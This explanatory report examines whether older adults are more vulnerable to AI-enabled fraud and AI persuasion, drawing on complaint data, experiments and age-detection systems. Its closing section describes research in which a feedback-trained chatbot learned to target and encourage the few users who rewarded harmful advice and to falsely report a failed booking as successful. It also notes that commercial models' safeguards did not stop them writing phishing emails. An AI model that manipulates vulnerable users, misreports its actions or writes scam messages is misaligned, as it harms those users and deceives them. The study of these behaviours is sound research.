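In a "grandparent" or "distress" scam, the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, and software can now imitate the relative's voice. The FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025 reported $893 million in losses, of which over $5 million came from these scams. The FBI doesn't break the $5 million down by age, and complaints can't show whether older people are worse at recognising a cloned voice. Older people may have more to lose from one, though, since the FTC found that their median losses were highest in frauds that began with a phone call.

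People aged 60 and over filed 14% of AI-related complaints to the FBI (3,143 of 22,364), compared with 20% of all complaints. They lost $352 million in the AI-related cases, or 39% of the total, which is close to their 37% share of losses from all complaints. A complaint counts as AI-related only if it contains information about AI, and the FBI believes many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, so the lower share of complaints doesn't show that fraudsters use AI on older people less often. The count may also include some frauds that were about AI but didn't use it, such as a fake investment in an AI company.

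The FTC's figures for older adults show no clear sign that AI caused the growth in fraud, although Inland News Today reports that AI has increased the volume of scams. Reported losses rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $1.6 billion in 2022, before chatbots such as ChatGPT were in wide use, and then to $3.0 billion in 2025. Losses grew by roughly half a billion dollars a year in both periods. AI could still have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off, but Novak points out that the FTC's report has no data on scams that use AI.

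### AI-written phishing emails sent to older volunteers

Experiments can at least test whether AI-written messages work on older people. Heiding and Lermen recruited 108 older volunteers through a computer club for seniors in northern California and a large community for older people in southern California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a behavioural study about emails. Each received one to three phishing emails written by commercial LLMs, such as an offer of free coffee from a charity event. Every email had its own link, which let the researchers see who clicked and led straight to a page explaining the study.

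Of the 268 emails, 12 led to a click, each by a different person, so 11% of the volunteers clicked, but on only 4.5% of the emails. Even if the volunteers were a random sample of older Americans, the true share who would click could be anywhere from about 6.5% to 18%. Eight of the 12 clicks came from the 91 emails written by Meta's models, while 33 emails from OpenAI's models and 40 from DeepSeek's produced none. This is poor evidence about which company's models are most persuasive, because there were so few clicks and the emails differed in content.

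Heiding and Lermen's experiment had no younger volunteers, so it can't show that older people are more susceptible. It also included no emails written by people, which might have worked just as well, so the AI's contribution is unknown. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' phishing study covered adults of all ages, but it did not test whether AI-written emails change the age difference.

Heiding and Lermen call the 12 people who clicked "compromised", which is too strong, since none of them entered a password or paid anything. Someone who clicks on an offer of coffee might well stop when the next page asks for a card number. But one of the 12, an 85-year-old retired physician, said in an interview that he had recently nearly lost money to a real phishing scam, and that his bank had declined the transaction.

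Heiding and Lermen acknowledge that the results could also be too low, because the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several messages within a few days. Members of a computer club may also be better than most people their age at spotting a bad link. Safeguards on commercial models did not reliably prevent them from writing phishing emails. The models in the study were all from 2025 and are weaker than those now available.

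### A week of texting with an AI

A single email makes little use of an LLM's ability to keep a conversation going for days. Gressel and colleagues tested whether an LLM could build the kind of trust that romance-baiting depends on. They told 22 participants that they would text with two people for seven days. One partner was a human operator, but the other was an LLM agent set up to text like a person.

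Participants trusted the LLM more than the human on established scales of emotional trust. If the two were equally good at winning trust, a difference that large would arise less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). Participants also complied with 46% of the LLM's requests and 18% of the human's.

The experiment makes it hard to argue that software is too impersonal to build trust, but with 22 participants, the exact size of these effects is uncertain. If each participant had received one request from each partner, the gap in compliance would amount to about six people. The result also depends on how skilled the human operators were, and real scam workers have scripts, training and quotas. The experiment imitated only the building of trust, not the stage when the fraudster asks for the victim's savings. The group was also too small to compare age groups, so the study provides no evidence on whether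 older people would trust an LLM partner more readily than younger people would.

The interviews suggest that criminals would want to use AI because most of their staff's work is talking to targets. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made the first contact with targets or kept the conversations going, and the other 13% handled the theft itself, management and technology. Gressel and colleagues found that scam operations already use LLMs widely. But the syndicates may be slow to replace their workers, because the current system is very profitable and much of the labour is forced.

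If LLMs replace the workers who talk to targets, the ages of the victims could change. Operators now drop unpromising targets early because weeks of conversation take up a worker's time. For example, if that time costs $200 per target and one target in 50 eventually pays, a target with $50,000 to lose brings in $1,000 on average and is worth pursuing, while one with $3,000 brings in $60 and is not. If an LLM lowers the cost to $5, both are worth pursuing. Fraudsters could then spend weeks talking to students and young workers, whom they currently have reason to ignore, as they do with people who have pensions. This change has not appeared in the FTC's median losses so far, and the figure for people in their twenties fell from about $417 in 2024 to $305 in 2025. But the median would barely move if a small number of them began to lose everything they had.

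## Does age predict how far an AI changes someone's mind?

Experiments in which volunteers discuss an opinion with an AI measure susceptibility more cleanly than loss records do. In these experiments, a short conversation with a chatbot noticeably shifts the average person's opinion. Age predicts the size of the shift only weakly, if at all, and results differ on whether older or younger adults shift more.

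### The average effect of a conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a 100-point scale, discussed the issue with an LLM instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no such conversation, and the researchers measured the effect as the difference between the groups' final ratings.

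The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message from it, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Newer models may well be more persuasive, although size alone helped only modestly. Models trained with ten times as much computing power moved opinions by about 1.6 points more.

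Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether models persuade better when given information about the person. In some conversations, the model received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. In others, the researchers combined these with nine personal details, including age and gender, and used all of this information to train the model or to choose among its possible replies. Tailoring added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

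A user's age therefore seems to be of little help to a model in choosing its arguments. But people of some ages could still be easier to persuade than others. If one person moves 15 points whatever argument the model uses, and another moves 3, tailoring the argument to each gains nothing, even though the first person is five times as persuadable. The tailoring experiments tested whether the best argument differs from person to person, not whether some people move further than others.

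Instructing models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Under the facts-and-evidence instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Ageing could plausibly make people more or less resistant to this kind of persuasion, because they check claims more slowly but have more knowledge to check them against.

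### Experiments that compared adults of different ages

Four experiments from 2026 compared age groups directly. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues at Kobe University in Japan), people saw an AI's objections to their own moral judgements. *Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting* (Chuan, Tang and colleagues) tested hospital information that GPT-4o had rewritten. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues), people talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan), people were given convincing explanations of wrong answers.

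| Experiment | Sample | Ages | Task | Result by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamura and colleagues | 130 adults in Japan | 19 to 28, and 65 to 83 | Rate two moral dilemmas before and after an AI's counterargument | Older adults' ratings moved more in one dilemma |
| Chuan and colleagues | 440 adults in the US | 18 and over (21 people were 65 or over) | Read original or AI-rewritten answers about clinical trials | Rewriting helped most at 65 and over, but the overall age pattern faded with more controls |
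| Frantzi and colleagues | 616 adults in the UK | 19 to 80 | Talk with an AI for about ten minutes | No age difference |
| Fan and colleagues | 205 adults, from a US university and an online work site | 18 and over (5 people were 65 or over) | Rate trust in explanations of right and wrong answers | People under 25 distinguished least between right and wrong |

### Moral dilemmas

Tamura and colleagues used two dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch sends the trolley down another track, where it kills one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Participants rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice the one person, on a scale from 1 to 6. They then watched a video of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view, read the argument aloud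 and gave a second rating.

In the switch dilemma, 39% of older adults and 23% of younger adults changed sides. In the footbridge dilemma, the figures were 41% and 32%. Across both dilemmas, chance could explain the age difference (p = 0.08). When everyone's ratings were compared, whether or not they changed sides, older adults' ratings moved further than younger adults' in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge one.

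Tamura and colleagues conclude that the AI's arguments influenced older adults more strongly. The experiment partly supports this, but other explanations also fit. Every participant heard a counterargument, so no group simply rated the dilemmas twice. The measure of movement also counted changes in either direction, so older adults would look more persuadable if they just gave less consistent answers from one rating to the next.

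The content of the argument could also matter. About two thirds of participants at first approved of pulling the switch, so most people heard an argument against sacrificing anyone. Tamura and colleagues cite earlier research in which older adults gave more weight than younger adults to moral rules of this kind. The argument may therefore have suited older adults' values, and a different one might have moved younger adults more.

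The researchers did not preregister the study, so they had not publicly committed to their analysis in advance. They estimated that the study could reliably detect only large differences, such as 50% of one group changing sides and 78% of the other. A real gap of the size they found could therefore miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The age groups also differed in their experience with chatbots, with 84% of the younger group having used an LLM before, compared with 12% of the older group. Experience didn't predict who changed sides, but the study had only nine younger adults without experience and nine older adults with it, too few to separate the effect of age from that of being new to chatbots.

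Confidence seems to have hidden part of the age difference in the switch dilemma. Older adults were surer of their first answers, and people who were surer changed sides less often. Before adjustment, older adults' odds of changing sides were about twice those of younger adults. After the researchers adjusted for confidence and several other traits, the odds were 4.6 times as high, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 15.5. If this result holds up, older adults are easier to sway than equally confident younger adults.

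In the footbridge dilemma, IQ predicted changes of mind and age did not. A 15-point higher IQ was associated with about 60% lower odds of changing sides. We can't tell from this whether cognitive ageing makes people easier to persuade, because an IQ score compares a person with others of the same age. A 75-year-old and a 22-year-old who both score 115 differ considerably in how many puzzles they can solve, but the analysis treats them as equal. Among the older adults alone, those who changed sides also had lower scores on nine of ten tests before any adjustment for age.

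Neither dilemma has an agreed answer, so a change of mind isn't an error. Older adults with lower scores may have given in to an argument they couldn't rebut, or they may have sensibly taken into account a point they had missed.

### Rewritten health information

Chuan and colleagues took the 11 most common questions on hospitals' web pages about clinical trials, which test new treatments on volunteers. Half of their 440 participants read the hospitals' answers. The other half read versions rewritten by GPT-4o, which was told to be brief, clear and empathetic and to encourage people to join trials. Readers needed about seven years of schooling to understand the rewritten answers and about eleven to understand the originals.

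Both versions improved people's attitudes to joining a trial. On a seven-point scale, the AI's version improved them by only 0.12 points more than the original did, but among people aged 65 and over the difference was 0.87 points.

That large figure comes from 21 people, of whom 14 read the AI's version and 7 the original. The overall pattern by age was statistically significant at first (p = 0.04), but not after the researchers also controlled for traits such as health literacy, fears about treatment and trust in the health system (p = 0.15). The advantage for the oldest group remained, at 0.75 points (p = 0.02). But with six age groups, one could easily stand out by chance. Multiplying the p-value by the number of comparisons, a common correction, would raise it to 0.12.

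Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with AI. Older readers may benefit more from plain language, which a good human editor could also have supplied. Plain language is a fair means of persuasion. But the rewritten answers were also more positive in tone, and GPT-4o was instructed to provide positive evidence, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the clarity or the optimism changed older readers' attitudes. A third version, equally plain but covering risks as much as benefits, would help to separate the two.

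The rewriting did not make people more willing to join a trial. After reading, 16% of those who saw the AI's version switched to saying they would join, compared with 18% of those who saw the original.

### A spoken conversation

Frantzi and colleagues had a control group, which the Kobe experiment lacked. Their participants rated whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some then talked with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while the control group recorded their own views without AI. The researchers told the model to hold one position or the other "if tenable", or gave it no position, but they never told it to persuade anyone.

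When the model was assigned the position that feminism has not gone far enough, it moved people 0.96 points towards that view compared with the control group. Relative to the length of the scale, this is about as large as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. When assigned the opposite position, the model moved people by only 0.38 points. With no assigned position, it still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

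These effects showed no sign of varying with age (p = 0.99). This is the best evidence against a large age difference, because the sample included 234 people aged 55 and over and the study measured changes of opinion in a real conversation. But it can't rule out a moderate difference, because splitting people by age group and by what the model argued left only a few dozen in each combination. The comparison could easily have missed a gap of half a point between the oldest and the youngest.

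### Misleading explanations

Fan and colleagues tested something closer to deception. Their participants saw 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right. The other 30 were wrong, and an LLM had written their explanations to be convincing, for example by citing statistics or adopting a neutral, expert tone. Participants rated how much they trusted each explanation from 1 to 7.

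| Age | People | Trust when the answer was wrong | Trust when the answer was right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 84 | 4.49 | 4.63 | 0.14 |
| 25 to 34 | 39 | 4.42 | 4.93 | 0.51 |
| 35 to 44 | 30 | 4.09 | 4.57 | 0.48 |
| 45 to 54 | 25 | 4.49 | 5.09 | 0.60 |
| 55 to 64 | 22 | 4.75 | 5.32 | 0.57 |
| 65 and over | 5 | 3.87 | 4.94 | 1.07 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that susceptibility falls with age, because older participants' trust dropped more when the answer was wrong. The drop was largest at 65 and over, but that group contained only five people. The researchers' statistical tests treated each answer from those five as if it came from a different person, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

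In the other rows, which age group seems more vulnerable depends on whether you look at discernment or response bias. People aged 55 to 64 were better than people under 25 at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they also trusted wrong answers more than any other age group did, because they were more trusting in general.

The youngest group's weak discernment may also have more to do with education than with age. Trust fell by 0.19 points among people with some college education or a two-year degree, and by 0.56 points among people with a bachelor's degree. Many of the participants under 25 were probably students at the university where Fan and colleagues recruited, and most students that young haven't finished a degree. The researchers analysed age and education separately, so the two results may reflect the same difference.

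### Trust in chatbots by generation

A larger study measured trust without any attempt to mislead. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026), 1,485 American adults put 20 ready-made questions to a system that looked like a chatbot but gave scripted answers. The questions covered cooking, travel, careers, illnesses and medicines. Participants rated the accuracy of each answer, then how trustworthy and human-like the system was.

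The youngest generation, Gen Z (18 to 26), trusted the system least and found it least human-like. On a human-likeness scale that ran up to 25, they scored it about 1.6 points lower than both Millennials (27 to 42) and Baby Boomers (58 to 77), a consistent but modest difference.

Trust did not rise steadily with age, though. Gen X (aged 43 to 57) gave above-average ratings for trustworthiness, while Baby Boomers' ratings were close to the average. Baby Boomers and Gen Z rated the answers as less accurate than average, and the two middle generations rated them as more accurate. A study that compared only students with pensioners would have missed the most trusting people.

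Half of the participants also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud. The voice made the system seem slightly more human-like and its answers slightly more accurate, by about the same amount in every generation. Cohn and colleagues report no such effect on overall trustworthiness. Whether the system called itself "I" made no difference to how human it seemed.

Cohn and colleagues compared a model based on generations with one based on age in years, and the generational model fitted better for several ratings. This shows only that trust rises and falls across the age range, because four separate groups can follow any curve, while age in years could follow only a straight line in their model. The comparison therefore can't distinguish the effects of growing up in a certain period from those of age, although Cohn and colleagues use it for that purpose.

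Earlier work on trust in technology is just as mixed. Among the studies that Cohn and colleagues review, younger people trusted voice assistants more than middle-aged people did, while older adults trusted a virtual clinician more than younger adults did. In an experiment with self-driving cars, neither age group was more trusting overall, but younger adults lost more trust after a failure. Fan and colleagues found the reverse, with people under 25 reacting least to a wrong answer. This may be because a wrong answer about medicine or law is harder to notice than a car's failure.

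Low trust also doesn't guarantee resistance to persuasion. Frantzi and colleagues looked for sycophancy in their 452 conversations, meaning constant validation and softened disagreement that leave users comfortable in their position. People rated the sycophantic conversations as considerably more persuasive, but their opinions moved no further. The comparison is rough because only about 40 conversations were free of sycophancy, but it is a reason not to treat people's ratings of a chatbot as a measure of its influence on them.

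### Recognising what an AI has made

Age differences in spotting AI-generated material seem to depend on the medium. Cohn and colleagues cite a study of German speakers aged 18 to 64 in which older participants were worse at detecting AI-generated audio, but age was not significantly related to detecting AI-generated images or text. In another study they cite, people aged 54 to 72 were more likely than people aged 20 to 38 to say synthetic voices sounded human.

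Hearing loss could explain some of this, as could having heard fewer synthetic voices when young. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that older adults may be at a disadvantage when a caller uses a cloned voice, even though they do no worse with images. The evidence is thin for people over 64, whom such callers often target, because the German study included none of them.

Cohn and colleagues cite research in which adults with an average age of 40 mostly could not tell AI-written text from human writing. People aged 13 to 23 mostly could not either, though the older and more educated among them did somewhat better.

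Recognising an AI also gives limited protection against its arguments. The participants in Kobe watched ChatGPT write its text on a screen, and about a third of them still changed sides.

### Better predictors than age

The difficulty of the question predicts persuasion more consistently than age does. In both of the Kobe dilemmas, people who found the dilemma harder were more likely to change sides. Fan and colleagues had an LLM rate the difficulty of their questions. On easy questions, participants' trust averaged 3.7 for wrong answers and 5.0 for right ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones (4.7 against 4.5). Trust in wrong answers was about a point higher on hard questions than on easy ones, a bigger difference than between any two age groups of reasonable size.

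How far an AI moves someone also depends on their starting opinion. Frantzi and colleagues' results imply that when their model argued that feminism has not gone far enough, someone who disagreed, starting at 8 out of 10, moved about 1.7 points towards the model's view, while someone who already agreed, starting at 2, moved only 0.2. People who already agree have less room to move, but the pattern was similar when the researchers left out those with extreme opinions. An age group could therefore look more persuadable on topics where it disagrees with the AI more often, and less persuadable on others.

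People who were more confident in their own answer were less swayed by the AI in the switch dilemma. The effect was in the same direction in the footbridge dilemma, but less certain (p = 0.06). The evidence on cognition is less consistent, since IQ mattered only in the footbridge dilemma. Among younger adults, test scores made no detectable difference in either dilemma. However, the younger adults were all students, and their IQ scores varied only about half as much as the older group's, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

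Temperament may matter too. In Chuan and colleagues' experiment, the AI's version worked better than the original for people who worried about a treatment's unknown effects (p = 0.002) and for people who disliked uncertainty (p = 0.03). Both patterns remained under the controls that weakened the overall age pattern. But the researchers tested many traits, so some of these results may be due to chance.

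Findings on general trust in AI conflict. In Fan and colleagues' study, participants who somewhat trusted AI beforehand rated wrong answers 4.80 on average, compared with 3.86 among those who somewhat distrusted it. In the Kobe study, trust in AI did not predict who changed sides.

The two experiments involved different tasks. Fan and colleagues' participants often had to take the AI's word for a fact they couldn't check, so their opinion of AI affected their rating. They were also rating trust itself, and someone who rates AI highly in general is likely to rate a particular answer highly too. The participants in Kobe heard reasons for a moral view, which they could weigh without relying on the AI's knowledge. If this explanation is right, trust in AI should matter for medical facts or investment tips, but much less for a debate about principles. The Kobe experiment was also small enough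 to miss a modest effect of trust.

### People missing from the samples

None of these experiments included anyone under 18, and most included few of the older people fraud investigators worry about. Chuan and colleagues recruited online, and only 11 of their 440 participants were retired. Fan and colleagues accepted only online workers who had completed at least 500 tasks. Everyone in Cohn and colleagues' study had used voice technology, and the researchers left out the generation older than the Baby Boomers.

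People can also drop out of a study because they have trouble using the equipment. Of the 870 people who passed Frantzi and colleagues' first attention check, about 29% are missing from the final analysis. Many of those who dropped out never opened the voice application, which the researchers mostly blame on technical difficulties. Such dropouts could add to the bias towards digitally skilled older people that Sultan and colleagues warned of.

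Tamura and colleagues avoided this problem by testing people in person. They had also originally recruited their older participants by randomly sampling the local residents' register. Even so, these older participants had agreed to come in on two separate days. Their average IQ was 116, compared with a norm of 100, and none reported a history of dementia.

Susceptibility may rise mainly in the minority of older people whose thinking has begun to decline, as Boyle and colleagues' work on scams and Alzheimer's disease suggests. If so, an experiment with healthy volunteers would show that age hardly matters. That result would be correct for most 75-year-olds but could be badly wrong for those at greatest risk.

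## How an AI system could recognise a vulnerable user

If susceptibility rises mainly in a minority of people at any age, a system that treats everyone over 75 as vulnerable will burden many who don't need protection and miss younger people who do. A system could look for one of three things: the user's age, a lasting impairment of judgement such as dementia, or a current situation such as a scam or a suicidal crisis. Companies already estimate age and look for crises. Age is the easiest of the three to verify but is a weak indicator of susceptibility. Impaired judgement is more relevant but much harder to infer from a chat. A scam or a crisis often shows in the conversation, although existing systems still miss many crises.

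### Estimating age

Age assurance is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, and the simplest is to ask. ChatGPT asks for an age when someone opens an account. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, requires users to affirm that they are at least 18. A child can get past either check with one false answer. Some US states now require app stores to verify users' ages and share them with developers. Anthropic uses this information to keep minors out of its mobile app, but the company can't correct a mistake in the store's records.

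Identity documents are stronger evidence of age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an outside company, Persona, can check the date of birth on a government ID and compare the photo with a selfie. This check shows who verified the account, but not who uses it afterwards. OpenAI stops predicting age once an account is verified, so a child who borrows a parent's verified account would probably get the adult version of ChatGPT.

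In some countries a live selfie is enough to verify age, and software estimates the person's age from their face. These estimates are least useful near the cut-off, because many 17-year-olds look like 19-year-olds. The software can also fail to read a face at all. *Help with age verification* (2026), a post on a website for blind and low-vision users of Apple products called AppleVis, describes a user who lost access to Claude after Anthropic found signs that a child had used the account. The face check kept failing, and the user had 28 days to pass it or lose the account permanently. One complaint can't show how common this is, but adults may be locked out as if they were children when the software can't read their faces.

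The fourth method is to predict age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals its model uses, including how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and what age they gave. The company's help page adds the general topics the user discusses. A prediction can override the declared date of birth, and when the prediction is uncertain, the system applies the protections for teenagers. Adults can then prove their age through Persona.

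Age prediction can mistake minors for adults and adults for minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, says that OpenAI's system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million young people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the version for teenagers. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate for adults.

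The missing error rate for adults matters because adults greatly outnumber minors. Suppose ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, 100 million of them under 18, and the system correctly flags 88% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 88 million minors and 45 million adults, so about a third of the people it treated as teenagers would be adults. The 5% is invented, but even a low error rate would affect millions of adults.

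In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with extra safeguards for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, gets this version automatically. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested this on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as puberty, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. Some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teenagers' version.

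If the system missed only 12% of teenagers and its errors were independent, it would miss all of three such accounts only about 0.2% of the time. However, the testers were imitating teenagers, and a week may be too short to build up a convincing pattern of use. Neither explains why the accounts stayed in the adult version after a user said they were 13. Anthropic describes a more direct approach, in which software flags users who say in conversation that they are under 18 and the company disables accounts it confirms belong to minors.

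These systems classify people as under or over 18. They don't distinguish a 30-year-old from an 80-year-old, and Common Sense Media found no meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated users registered as 13 and 17.

### Inferring impaired judgement from language

Researchers who look for signs of dementia in language typically record people doing a set task, such as describing a drawing, and train software to distinguish patients from healthy volunteers. Possible signs include long pauses, vague words such as "thing", and sentences that repeat an idea. Because everyone describes the same drawing, the software can also detect when a person leaves out details that others mention.

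Ordinary chat provides much less evidence of a user's vulnerability. Typed messages don't show pauses unless the app records keystroke timing, and autocorrect corrects spelling mistakes. One user may ask for a recipe and another for help with a tax form, so their messages aren't comparable. Short or muddled sentences can come from tiredness, a small screen or writing in a second language. Someone who keeps asking the same question may have forgotten the answer or been dissatisfied with it.

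Comparing a person's messages with their own earlier ones would avoid some of these problems, because a lifelong habit of writing in fragments would no longer look like a symptom. But the company would have to keep and analyse years of private conversations, and a new phone or a new medicine could also change how someone writes.

Even a perfect dementia detector would flag some people who handle fraud well and miss others who are already at risk. People with cognitive decline don't always seem more vulnerable to scams, and work by Boyle and colleagues suggests that susceptibility can appear years before dementia.

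### How often a flag would be right

Results from clinics can also mislead because of who takes part. A detector's sensitivity is the share of impaired people it flags, and its specificity is the share of unimpaired people it leaves alone. Neither figure gives the chance that a flagged person is impaired, which also depends on the base rate, meaning how common impairment is in the group:

share of flags that are correct = (b × s) / [b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − t)]

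Here b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and t the specificity. Suppose that 5% of users have impaired judgement, and that a detector has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of 1,000 users, 50 are impaired and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 who are not impaired. Only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30%, are correct.

The table applies the same detector to groups with other base rates, all of them invented:

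| Group of 1,000 people | Impaired | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study, half of them patients | 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| Older users | 150 | 120 | 85 | 59% |
| All users | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Younger users | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

If impairment is much rarer among chatbot users than among clinic patients, a detector that works very well in a clinic could be wrong about most of the chatbot users it flags. This could happen even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, which they probably wouldn't. Knowing a user's age helps, because a flag is more likely to be correct in an age group where impairment is common.

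Even a flag that is right only 30% of the time is informative, because it raises the chance that the user is impaired from 5% to 30%. That might justify explaining a contract more plainly, but hardly calling the user's family. For 80% of flags to be correct among all users, the detector would need a specificity of about 99% with no loss of sensitivity.

### Recognising a scam or a crisis

The bank teller who warned Jane Isay that she was being scammed could recognise the danger from her large cash withdrawal on a caller's instructions, without needing to assess her memory. Many scams follow a similar script, in which a stranger claims authority, demands speed and secrecy, and asks for money in a form that is hard to recover. This combination is seldom innocent, even though each element can be. A chatbot can see the same evidence when a user pastes in a scam message or asks how to carry out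 the caller's instructions.

Scams are rare among conversations, so most of the conversations a scam detector flags can be harmless. Suppose 50 conversations in 10,000 contain a scam script. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 40 of them along with 995 harmless conversations, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. With the same sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, it would flag about 10 harmless conversations, and about 80% of its flags would be correct.

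Such a high specificity is more plausible for detecting scam scripts than for detecting impaired judgement, because few honest callers ask a customer to move savings in secret. The detector would still have to distinguish a victim from a novelist writing about one. Even at 99.9% specificity, someone who has one harmless conversation a day would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. But a mistaken scam warning is about a message rather than the person, and the user can check it by ringing the bank on a number they already have.

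Romance-baiting is harder to detect because the fraudster may talk only about work and family for weeks, probably in a different app. A chatbot that sees only the victim's eventual question about a trading site has missed most of the conversation. Fraudsters who use LLMs can also keep varying their wording, although they still have to ask for money at some point.

Companies have had more practice with users in crisis. Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into categories, over conversations on Claude's website. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner offers helplines and trained professionals. Anthropic doesn't say how many crises the classifier misses, but it publishes results for Claude's replies. On single messages that clearly involved risk, three models from late 2025 responded appropriately at least 98.6% of the time. In longer conversations, two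 of the same models did so 86% and 78% of the time. These lower figures don't come from failures of recognition alone, because longer conversations also test more skills, such as knowing when to ask a clarifying question.

Common Sense Media found serious gaps in ChatGPT's alerts to parents. Its testers opened more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. In separate tests that ran for weeks, four alerts arrived, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure.

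Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. OpenAI offered another explanation: accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some test accounts had been linked for less time, but others had been linked for longer, so the delay can explain only some of the missing alerts.

ChatGPT both missed prompts that called for help and gave crisis resources unnecessarily. Psychiatrists identified 201 prompts that called for a helpline, a professional or some other medical resource. After the launch of the teenagers' version, ChatGPT offered no such resource in response to 26% of them. It also gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that the psychiatrists thought didn't need one. Teenagers who constantly see such advice may stop reading it.

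### Privacy, stigma and concealment

Every method of detecting vulnerable users involves examining private information. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI, announcing that some users might have to show an ID, called this "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one. Persona, which checks the ID or selfie, deletes it within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Predicting age from behaviour requires no document, but it means analysing how everyone uses the service, including adults who are never flagged.

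A scam detector doesn't need to keep a conversation after showing a warning, but a judgement about someone's mind is useful only if the system stores it for later conversations. A stored note that a person may have dementia could do real damage if it reached an insurer or a relative who wanted their savings. It would also be very hard to contest. An adult whom ChatGPT takes for a teenager can look up their age category in the settings and disprove it with a passport, but there is no similar document to prove sound judgement. Of the 135 people flagged in the base-rate example, 95 would have a false label stored about them, perhaps without knowing it.

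People who expect such a label may also stop saying things that would reveal a problem. Teenagers already have reason to give a false age, people worried about their memory may hide their lapses, and fraudsters tell their victims to keep quiet. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, a user registered as 13 described going without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but also recommended talking to an adult. A real teenager who took back these statements might have been joking or frightened of what would happen next.

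### Using the same inference to exploit people

Knowing that a person is lonely, trusting and well off helps a fraudster as much as it helps someone trying to protect them. The romance-baiting workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed collected this information deliberately. An AI system can also learn to single out susceptible people without anyone intending it, if developers train it to win users' approval.

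Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. Another LLM played the users and rated the chatbot's replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over repeated rounds, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of the replies that earned approval. In one setting, users confided in it as if to a therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence. Most approved of sound advice, but some approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while still advising the rest responsibly.

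If 98 of 100 users prefer sound advice and two prefer encouragement to give in to a temptation, a chatbot that treats everyone the same can please at most 98. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100, so training rewards it for finding any clue that separates them. In the main experiment, the clue was a background description implying that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without such an explicit clue. The chatbot therefore needs only a clue that predicts which response a user will approve of, not a concept of vulnerability. Age could become such a clue if, for instance, older or younger users rewarded flattery more often, but the experiment didn't vary age.

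The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in safety training did little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. In another setting, the chatbot had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of making the booking at all. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change in the chatbot that targeted 2% of its users. Nobody knows what share of real users would reward harmful encouragement, and the chatbots were small by today's standards.

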